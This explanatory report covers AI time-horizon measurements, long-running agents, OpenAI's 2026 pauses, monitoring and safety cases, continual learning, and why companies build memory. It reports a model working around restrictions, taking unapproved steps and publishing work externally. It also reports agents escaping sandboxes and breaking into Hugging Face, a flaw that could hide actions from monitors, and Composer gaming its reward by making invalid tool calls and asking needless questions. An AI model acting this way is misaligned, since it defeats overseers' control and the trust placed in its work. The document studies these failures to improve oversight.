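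The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could split the work. Much of the Bun translation was work of this kind, so 64 instances could do it in parallel. Fixing the compiler errors was closer to what METR means by a long task, because the parts of the program depended on one another.

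### From 214 minutes to a work week

| Model | 50% time horizon | When METR reported it | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | January 2026 | 137 minutes on the older set of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | February 2026, corrected in March | Confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | May 2026 | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |
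| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | November 2026 | Human times mostly estimates |

In January METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which produced the figure of 214 minutes for GPT-5. In March METR (2026) reported fixing a mistake in regularisation, a technique that limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data. The fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

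By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, to place the model between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left its upper limit very uncertain. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

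Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the tasks had become too easy for the models only at a 50% success rate, and that the models still had plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. This objection is fair when judging whether a user can leave an agent unattended, since few people would accept an even chance of failure. But METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

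Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing depend on the period covered. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a little more than tripling each year. METR's January 2026 figures gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or about a 7-fold increase per year, and 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold.

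However, equal multiples may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the tenfold rise from GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) to OpenAI's o1 (about 40 minutes) was between 2 and 30 minutes. The later rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 was entirely outside that range, so it probably took more improvement than the same multiple would have taken earlier.

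*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tasks that METR published on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year. The new tasks are long enough to measure such models, but the one-week figure is less certain than it looks because METR estimated most of the human times instead of timing people.

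The new set also includes tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, which every model had clearly failed a year earlier.

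### Why a long horizon doesn't make an agent safe to leave

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial, and its sample of human testers too small and biased, to support the conclusions people draw from them. METR has acknowledged much of the first point. Software scores the tasks automatically, the tasks involve no other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. The lack of penalties matters most for unattended work, because an agent that deletes the wrong file in a company's live system may destroy something nobody can restore, while in a test it loses only one attempt.

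Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

Naam estimates from such data that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. OpenAI's figure is already adjusted upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

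Part of this gap comes from how people measure the human time. METR's testers are new to each task, while a researcher who knows the project may finish the same job far sooner, so it counts as a shorter task. Naam estimates that effect at up to tenfold, which is too little to explain the whole gap. The kinds of tasks OpenAI's staff give agents may also have changed as the models improved, which would also affect the success rates. Still, anyone deciding how long to let an agent work unsupervised should give these results more weight than METR's horizon.

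### A later end to the session

Even a session that lasts for hours or days eventually ends. An agent building a web shop, for example, finishes its session when it hands over the shop. If the developer also deletes the progress file and the code, the next run starts from nothing.

In practice, developers keep the code, and often the notes with it. A new Claude Code run in the same folder can then read the old progress file, even without the memory that chats and Cowork share. The files in the folder determine what carries over, and the user can inspect or delete them.

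The greater change is in how often a person checks the work during a run. A chat user can read each reply before asking for the next step, but during a 24-hour run an agent may build on its own mistake for hours before anyone looks. OpenAI encountered this danger in 2026 with a long-running model it was using internally. Companies can restore some of these checks by having the agent stop for approval, as the early products did, but the run then takes longer and someone has to be available.

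Long runs may also lengthen the training episode. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows but has not said how it assigned credit during training. If it gave a reward when a task was finished and credited everything that led up to it, then the episode covered the whole task across all its windows, and training reinforced summaries written in one window for being useful in a later one.

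## OpenAI's long-running internal model and the pause of 2026

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and was allowing limited, monitored use of it inside the company.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that while pursuing its tasks, the model sometimes worked around restrictions on what it could access and took steps its users had not approved. In one case, it published its work outside the company. OpenAI's usual tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor, then restored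 limited access. It didn't say how long the pause lasted, but by 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks.

### What a longer run changes

OpenAI first explains that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, while this one often kept trying. Such persistence helps a model with hard maths problems but also gives it more chances to do something unwanted.

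A simple calculation shows how much the number of chances matters. Suppose each action has a one in a thousand chance of being unwanted, regardless of what came before. The chance of at least one unwanted action in a run of $n$ actions is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

which is about 2% for 20 actions and 86% for 2,000. The one in a thousand is only an illustration, since OpenAI published no such rate.

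A developer can't work out the risk of a long run just by measuring the failure rate in many short tests and adjusting for the greater number of chances to fail, because later actions depend on earlier ones. Short tests end before a model reaches the conditions of a long run. After three hours, it may have met the same restriction forty times, or be working from a summary that leaves out half of what the user asked for.

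The new model could work for longer than its predecessors and gave up less readily. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the same model on short and long assignments, so some of the problems it attributed to long runs may instead come from the model's tendency to keep trying, which could also cause problems within an hour.

### Judging the whole run

Many safety controls check one action at a time and allow it, block it or ask the user. Suppose a company lets its agent read the customer list, write reports and publish them on the website. An agent asked to publicise the company's success could read the list, write a report that names every customer and put it online. Each action is permitted, but together they publish private data, even if the agent intended no harm.

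OpenAI therefore wants a monitor to check what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed. Asking the user to approve sensitive steps doesn't solve the problem, because a user who sees one request in the ninth hour may not know what the previous eight hours of work were leading up to.

A long run also lets the model learn from refusals. Each blocked attempt gives it some information about what the control looks for, and OpenAI warns that a model can discover an approval system's blind spots this way. *MONA* proposed short horizons partly to remove the incentive for such multi-step plans. Making a system myopic would not be enough if its episode were as long as the run, because the model would benefit from getting round a restriction within the same run. OpenAI did not attribute any of these failures to cross-session memory.

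The new monitor checks the run in progress for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect the model's actions. These changes restore some of the human checks that disappear when an agent works all day, but the person deciding whether to continue is often the one who wants the job finished. Too many false alarms could also lead users to press "continue" without looking. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

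### Tests as long as the work

OpenAI argues that a test should resemble real use in both the kind of work and the length of the run. In one of its cases, the model took an hour to find a way past a restriction, so a 30-minute test would have recorded good behaviour.

OpenAI turned the model's failures into tests designed to provoke similar behaviour, and reports that models which did better on them also behaved more safely in actual use. This is useful evidence that the tests measure something real, although OpenAI gave no figures. Longer tests cost more, so a developer with a fixed budget can run fewer and will learn less about rare failures.

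OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything, and that a developer should release a model to a few people first, watch it closely and be ready to withdraw it. One objection is that failures found this way have real consequences. By the time OpenAI withdrew the work its model had published, other people had used it in their own projects. Pausing a model doesn't undo what it has already done, which Zhu and Cai call environmental persistence.

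### Instructions late in a run

OpenAI's finding that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs is the strongest evidence that length itself matters. OpenAI did not explain why this happened. Compaction is one possible cause, since a summary may drop a restriction the user stated hours before. Even if the instruction is still in the context window, it may be one sentence among hundreds of pages of mostly newer code and test results.

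OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and says it then stayed aligned with its users' intent through longer runs. OpenAI didn't publish how large the improvement was or the run length at which the problem returned. As with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also didn't describe how it assigned credit, so the length of the training episode is unknown.

Better recall can't fix every failure described in the post. In at least one case, the model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was working around a control, so the failure clearly didn't come from forgetting the control. These statements made the problem easier to detect, and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on such statements.

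### What the replay test can show

OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved during internal use and running the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. The company did not publish the number of cases, the share caught or how often the monitor stopped harmless work.

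A replay of this kind can show that a monitor recognises failures the developer already knows about. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch new ones, especially when the same incidents have guided the design of the safeguards. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model may also behave differently in a rerun, because its output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A rerun in which the model does nothing wrong does not test whether the monitor can detect failures.

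The small number of serious cases also limits what the test can show. If the set contained 20 such cases and the monitor caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The label "low severity" also needs some caution. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on a machine. It timed out before it ran and did no harm, but a company that judged the attempt rather than the outcome might have rated it as more serious.

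OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access. This is better evidence than the replay about unexpected situations, though it covers only a few weeks of limited use and only the problems OpenAI noticed.

### From one model to every frontier training run

OpenAI paused work on its models twice more that summer and autumn. The first of these followed an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

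| Pause in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Internal access to the long-running model | Unwanted behaviour in use |
| August, two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model |
| September, 11 days | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet |

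OpenAI already monitored frontier reinforcement learning and high-risk internal use, and in August it extended this monitoring to more of the work in which models use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that automated investigators examine the full sequence of events when a first check raises a concern. When an alert indicates a likely breach of critical security limits, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the safety decision no longer rests only with the user. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

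On 28 September, during the third pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable) could continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers use them to justify developing a system, which it took to include training, as well as releasing it.

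In a safety case for a long-running model, the developer might claim that a training run will cause no serious harm outside its sandbox, the closed environment in which the model works. The developer could support this by arguing that the model rarely tries to escape, that the sandbox contains it when it does, and that a monitor alerts someone in time if the sandbox fails. The July post offers some evidence about the model's behaviour and the monitor, but it gives no rates, so a reviewer couldn't tell how strong the evidence is on either point. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

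According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide what it is doing.

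*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the management rules. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

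The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's long-running model had misbehaved during internal use and evaluation. A safety case that followed the guidelines would therefore not have had to address the misbehavior that prompted the July post.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the full list would be a great improvement but still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a list of known risks leaves out the unknown ones. He would also count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which would have included the command that timed out.

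The same post quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. Astra had a similar fault to the long-running model, two months after OpenAI described how it had improved that model. Evidently, training that reduces a fault in one model doesn't guarantee that its successors will be free of it.

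### What has followed

OpenAI resumed frontier training and internal use on 1 October, three days after it called for safety cases. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had sent teams of agents to attack its own defences and had repaired the weaknesses they found. OpenAI's quoted explanation doesn't mention a safety case for the resumed runs.

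The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers at METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. This bears directly on the plan to judge whole runs, because a monitor can't judge a whole run if part of it is missing. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

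In late October OpenAI published a more informative replay. It ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay covered only one known incident, but an alert that early would have given staff a chance to intervene.

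The September escape from the sandbox was a harder test of the monitoring because it was new. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, which closes part of the gap in the September guidelines. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. But outsiders have little to check, since none of the nine posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November is presented as a safety case. In the September guidelines, OpenAI promises internal overseers access to the cases but promises the public only the findings of investigations after serious incidents.

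On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether a model's reasoning would reveal that it was doing so. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

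Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed extending the principle to other companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, explains that each developer would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first level to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

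## Continual learning: what developers announced and what they shipped

OpenAI now reviews a model before its staff start using it and again before release. In the products covered so far, ordinary use after release does not change the model's weights. Some developers want models that keep learning while people use them. Google researchers have built small models of this kind, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in March 2026 that it was retraining its own model on its users' work as often as every five hours.

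### Notes or weights

If a law firm keeps having to tell its assistant to write dates with the day first, the software can save the instruction as a note and insert it into each new session. Alternatively, the developer can train the model on the corrections, so that its weights make "3 May" more likely than "May 3" without a note. Both count as continual learning. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field mostly treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, which is the first approach. OpenAI and Anthropic also take this approach in their background processes, both called dreaming.

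Notes are easy to correct, because each one is a separate record that someone can edit, date or delete. But as the store grows, old notes sink in the search results until the system stops finding them, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls functional forgetting. A lesson stored in the model's weights doesn't have to be searched for and may carry over to cases the training never included. But it is spread across many weights, so a developer can't easily tell where it came from or remove it if it is wrong.

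Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, who founded the start-up Engram, think stored notes will never be enough by themselves. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview on Sequoia Capital's podcast, Biderman argues that a search only helps a model that knows what to look for. Lin adds that an employee may connect a colleague's project with something she half remembers, without being asked to search for it. *When Memories Get Good*, however, points out that newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant notes and predicts that learning from stored notes will become quite useful in 2026 and 2027.

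Neither side has yet shown a clear success. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* favours the first route but says that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

### Why changing the weights is hard

The same weights take part in many skills. Training a model on a new programming language may change weights it also uses for French and make its French worse. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. One remedy is to mix old training examples with the new ones. Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an *adapter*. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, explains that LoRA works for small changes but not for large new skills.

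Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting still is. The same article reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. Stephanie Chan, an AI researcher, considers forgetting less of an issue than it was, because large models have more capacity and their skills interfere less. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But Chan also notes that most current remedies, including LoRA, work for a single step and don't accumulate. A developer who wants a model to learn every day needs later updates to work as well as the first.

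Giving each user a personal model is also expensive. A server normally uses one copy of the weights to handle many people's requests together. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, explains that this saving disappears if everyone's weights differ. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each also takes up 140 gigabytes of storage, so separate copies for a million users would need 140 million gigabytes. Adapters are far smaller, which makes them practical for a company or a team. Transformer compares the memory for one to a short iPhone video.

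Someone also has to decide what the model should learn. Lin says that in much real work, a good result is hard to define. A programmer in a hurry may accept faulty code. Malicious users could also easily corrupt a model that updated after every piece of feedback.

### How Nested Learning works

In November 2025 Google researchers published *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), which presented a method that attracted wide attention. The paper starts from the two speeds at which an ordinary language model handles information. Attention compares each new token with the earlier ones in the context window. It adapts immediately but keeps nothing once the context is gone. The feedforward blocks hold what the model learned in training and don't change in use.

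Their design, Hope, adds speeds in between. It replaces each feedforward block with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. While the model reads, each block keeps its weights fixed and adds up the corrections it should make. At the end of its interval, it makes them all at once. In simplified form, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \sum_{t=1}^{C} \eta_t \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}; x_t)$$

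where $\theta$ stands for the block's weights, $C$ for the number of tokens in its interval and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction that would increase the model's error fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step.

For example, a fast block might update every 512 tokens and a slow one every 2,048. If the model reads about one language and then another, the second may overwrite what the fast block stored about the first, while the slow block still holds some of it. Training also links the blocks' starting values, so the fast block can recover lost knowledge. The full version of Hope also replaces attention with a memory module that learns how to adjust its own updates.

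Weight changes made this way don't necessarily last beyond the session. In one version of the design, the faster blocks return to their starting values when the context ends. To keep what the model learned, a developer would have to save the altered weights, and doing so for each user would bring back the cost of personal models.

### What Hope achieved, and at what size

The most relevant experiment used two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang. Models first learned each language separately from text in the context window and translated phrases into English. They then learned both, one after the other. In the second setup, an ordinary model's scores fell almost to the level it reached without the text. A version of Hope with three additional levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's scores on each language alone.

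For another test, Behrouz and colleagues adapted Llama 3 models, the larger with 8 billion weights, and trained them on 15 billion more tokens. The models had to learn new categories over time, such as the 77 kinds of question bank customers ask. Hope beat the other continual-learning methods on all three datasets.

The versions of Hope that the team trained from scratch were much smaller, with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. The larger one averaged 58.0% on common-sense and language tests, against 53.4% for a comparable standard model. Removing the chain of blocks lowered its score by less than one percentage point, so most of that advantage came from other parts of the design. The standard model was still better at finding details in a text it had just read, scoring 67.3% on one such test against Hope's 41.9%.

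In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Google's announcement, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) said the approach could "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper says more cautiously that the problem is not "solved" in general, because a network of limited size has to lose something to make room for new information. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Among the remaining tasks, he listed letting a model collect its own training data and work out which problem it is trying to solve. The language experiment supports a stronger claim than Liu's, since the ordinary model lost most of what it had learned and Hope kept nearly all of it. But that one test covered only two languages, so it does not show whether Hope would retain as much over a year of office work.

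### What the companies promised

In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. It is unclear from these quotations whether they meant learning in the weights or in stored memory. In 2026 Anthropic released dreaming for its agents, which writes text files. Those files may have satisfied some customers, but they fall short of Douglas's prediction if agents still can't reliably improve with experience.

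Google's position is less clear. According to Biderman, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at a Sequoia event in 2026 that memory and continual learning needed new breakthroughs. This is a competitor's paraphrase, and the claim helps justify Engram's existence. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had mentioned Titans, the design Hope developed from, as something Google could build into future Gemini models. Google presented Hope itself as a proof of concept in its announcement.

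In its posts about ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI promises better recall through stored information. Biderman says all the leading laboratories are thinking about continual learning but treat it as "more of a product kind of effort right now" and put most of their money and staff into larger general models.

Engram promises the most. It says on its website that "Our models are always training", and Lin imagines everybody having their own model. The company trains adapters on a team's documents and conversations, and says it is working with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI firm Harvey. Biderman claims that a trained model can answer some questions in 100 tokens when the best general models would use 100,000. He gives no test results, and neither founder mentions a public release. Asked what would count as a breakthrough, Lin described an intern that people could teach over time and that actually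 got better, and said she thinks everybody is waiting to see that.

### A model retrained every five hours

Businesses can already pay to adjust a model's weights. Google's Vertex AI service, for example, lets customers train LoRA adapters for Gemini. But the customer starts each round of training, and the model doesn't learn from use between rounds.

Cursor has gone further with Composer, the model behind its programming agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues from 26 March 2026, describes the cycle. Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens of its work with users. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and reinforcement learning adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

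A programmer who rejects Composer's edit in the morning may therefore help change the model that another user works with that afternoon. Her rejection carries over between sessions as a tiny change in the weights that Cursor's users share. The other user can't read her code in that change, and Composer doesn't learn her individual preferences. Sharing one model also saves Cursor the expense of separate weights for each user.

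In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor measured these small improvements itself. It repeats the process several times a day, so each round doesn't need to bring a large gain. Cursor still replaces the underlying model from time to time. It built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

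Training on live use also produced unwanted behaviour. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of replies containing edits dropped until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

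Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit. As agents take on longer jobs, it expects to wait several hours and then learn from the user's judgment of the whole result. If Cursor applies that judgment to every step the agent took, each training episode will span the whole job.

| Announcement | What changes with experience | What people could use |
|---|---|---|
| Dreaming from OpenAI and Anthropic | Stored text | Released products |
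| Hope, November 2025 | Some of a research model's weights | A proof of concept, no product announced |
| Amodei's and Douglas's forecasts | Not specified | No product attached |
| Engram, 2026 | An adapter for each team | Work with partners, no public release mentioned |
| Composer, March 2026 | All the weights of one shared model | A released product |

### Why a safety test expires

An outside institute that tests a model for dangerous abilities assumes that users will get the model it tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, to show how updating a model's weights during deployment would make that assumption false.

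Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and passes its test. Some users then object to its refusals and say they are security professionals, which is true of many of them. If training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, it learns that complying after an objection is usually rewarded. After thousands of conversations, it refuses much less often, although nobody has attacked it and the test report still describes the original version.

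Training a model to refuse changes the same weights that later learning would alter. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she first gave in 2025, Chan cites evidence that this makes refusals fragile. Researchers found that even training on harmless, widely used data can weaken a model's safety training. In another case, someone trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on a small collection of web text, after which it behaved like a model that had never had safety training. These were single rounds of retraining with no developer checking for damage, so they show that safety training can wear away, but not how fast it would in a product like Composer.

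A changing model might also learn to recognise a test. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when its environment is artificial and behaves differently there. Composer did this while training in simulations, so the problem doesn't depend on continual learning. But frequent testing could make it worse. Chan warns that a model might adapt to repeated tests, especially if the results feed back into its training.

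Stored memory can also make a test out of date, because an assistant that behaved well with no notes may behave differently after a year of accumulating them. A tester can repeat the test by loading the same notes into the same model. If the model's weights change continuously, the tester would need a saved copy of each version.

### Updating in batches, and what it costs

Cursor's practice suggests that a developer can collect what a model should learn, train a new version separately, test it and only then release it. Each version stays fixed while people use it, so every user gets a model that has passed the tests. Developers have always released new models this way, but much less often.

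The first problem with frequent updates is that they leave little time for testing. At one update every five hours, Cursor could release more than 30 versions in a week. If an expert team needed a week to test whether one version would help with biological weapons, its results would describe a model that Cursor had already replaced. Cursor's own checks have to be fast and automatic. Jackson and colleagues describe them as a search for significant regressions and don't mention tests for dangerous abilities.

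Cursor wants to train each version of its model on data that the same version produced. If a new version spent a week in testing, the only fresh data would come from the older version still in use. Jackson and colleagues say this mismatch makes training harder and increases the risk of over-optimising.

Frequent tests can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the 1,000 harmful requests in a test. If the next version refuses 97.5%, it has answered five more, a difference that could easily be chance. Twenty such drops would bring the rate down to 88%, and at Cursor's pace that could take about four days. Each version might still look acceptable beside the one before it. The developer can avoid this by comparing every version with the one that was fully tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar rule, which would require a model to repeat the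 full tests if it moves too far from its tested state, but says nobody yet has a mature way to measure that distance.

Personal models would multiply the testing required. In one of Chan's hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates each minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day, far too many to test each one the way developers now test a major release.

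Less demanding checks may cover part of the gap. A separate classifier can screen a model's answers during use, however the model's weights have changed. Testers can also check that some aspects of a model's behaviour stay the same while others change. In Chan's example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic laws equally well by day and by night, even after the laws change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that researchers will learn to identify the internal mechanisms behind a refusal and confirm after each update that they still work. This could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes, but the tools for it don't exist yet. Chan says that classifiers and tests for consistent behaviour haven't been tried on continually learning models, and she doubts they would be enough.

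## Why companies want assistants that remember

Memory costs money to run, brings privacy complaints and gives attackers a way to plant lasting instructions. Four commercial motives could explain why companies accepted these drawbacks: memory can make an assistant more useful, keep people coming back, make it harder for them to leave, and help choose advertisements. The companies stress usefulness in their announcements. The case for the other three motives rests partly on how the companies earn money and what they have done.

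### Less repetition

When OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024, it said that remembering past chats "saves you from having to repeat information". A year later, Google promised Gemini users "no more starting over from scratch". *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), an essay on how companies describe memory, collects these and similar lines. It also cites a newsletter by Meagan Rochelle, who teaches people to use AI, for readers "tired of re-explaining your life to ChatGPT". She suggests that they tell it facts about themselves once, such as having two children and a creative business. Rochelle doesn't run an assistant, so her advice is some evidence that the annoyance exists outside the companies' marketing.

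Google has made the most direct claim about demand. When it let Gemini read Gmail and Photos in January 2026, Woodward called this the answer to "a top user request". He gave no figures, and the request he described was for connections to other Google apps, not for memory of old chats. Usage figures for chat memory wouldn't show how many people want it either, because most of the companies switched it on by default and many users never chose it.

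### An assistant for life

The companies had promised convenience, and in 2025 they began to promise that assistants would also get to know their users. On 4 April Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, described Copilot as remembering "not just what you said, but who you are". Six days later Altman announced that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations. TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces his post, in which he said the feature pointed towards "ai systems that get to know you over your life". By the end of the month Meta was advertising its new app as "built to get to know you".

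Gaertner traces how these companies first offered to remember information, then the user, and then the user's whole life. ChatGPT could not know anyone over a lifetime in April 2025, but Gaertner treats the slogans as evidence of what companies think people want, not of how the systems work.

Altman's post is still useful evidence because it describes an aim beyond fixing an annoyance. He returned to the idea on Sequoia Capital's podcast in May 2025, saying "your life just keeps appending". To append is to add to the end of a file, as software does with each new message in a chat. Taken literally, the phrase describes an assistant with no boundary between sessions. A list of saved preferences would be enough to spare users some repetition, so that goal doesn't explain the lifelong assistant. Altman's explanation was that such a system would be "extremely useful and personalized".

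### Reasons to come back

"The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes," OpenAI wrote on the day of Altman's post. If that is true, a user gets better answers in her tenth month than in her first, and has more reason to return. OpenAI presented this as a benefit to users. It is reasonable to infer that the company also wanted the feature to retain customers, since it sells subscriptions.

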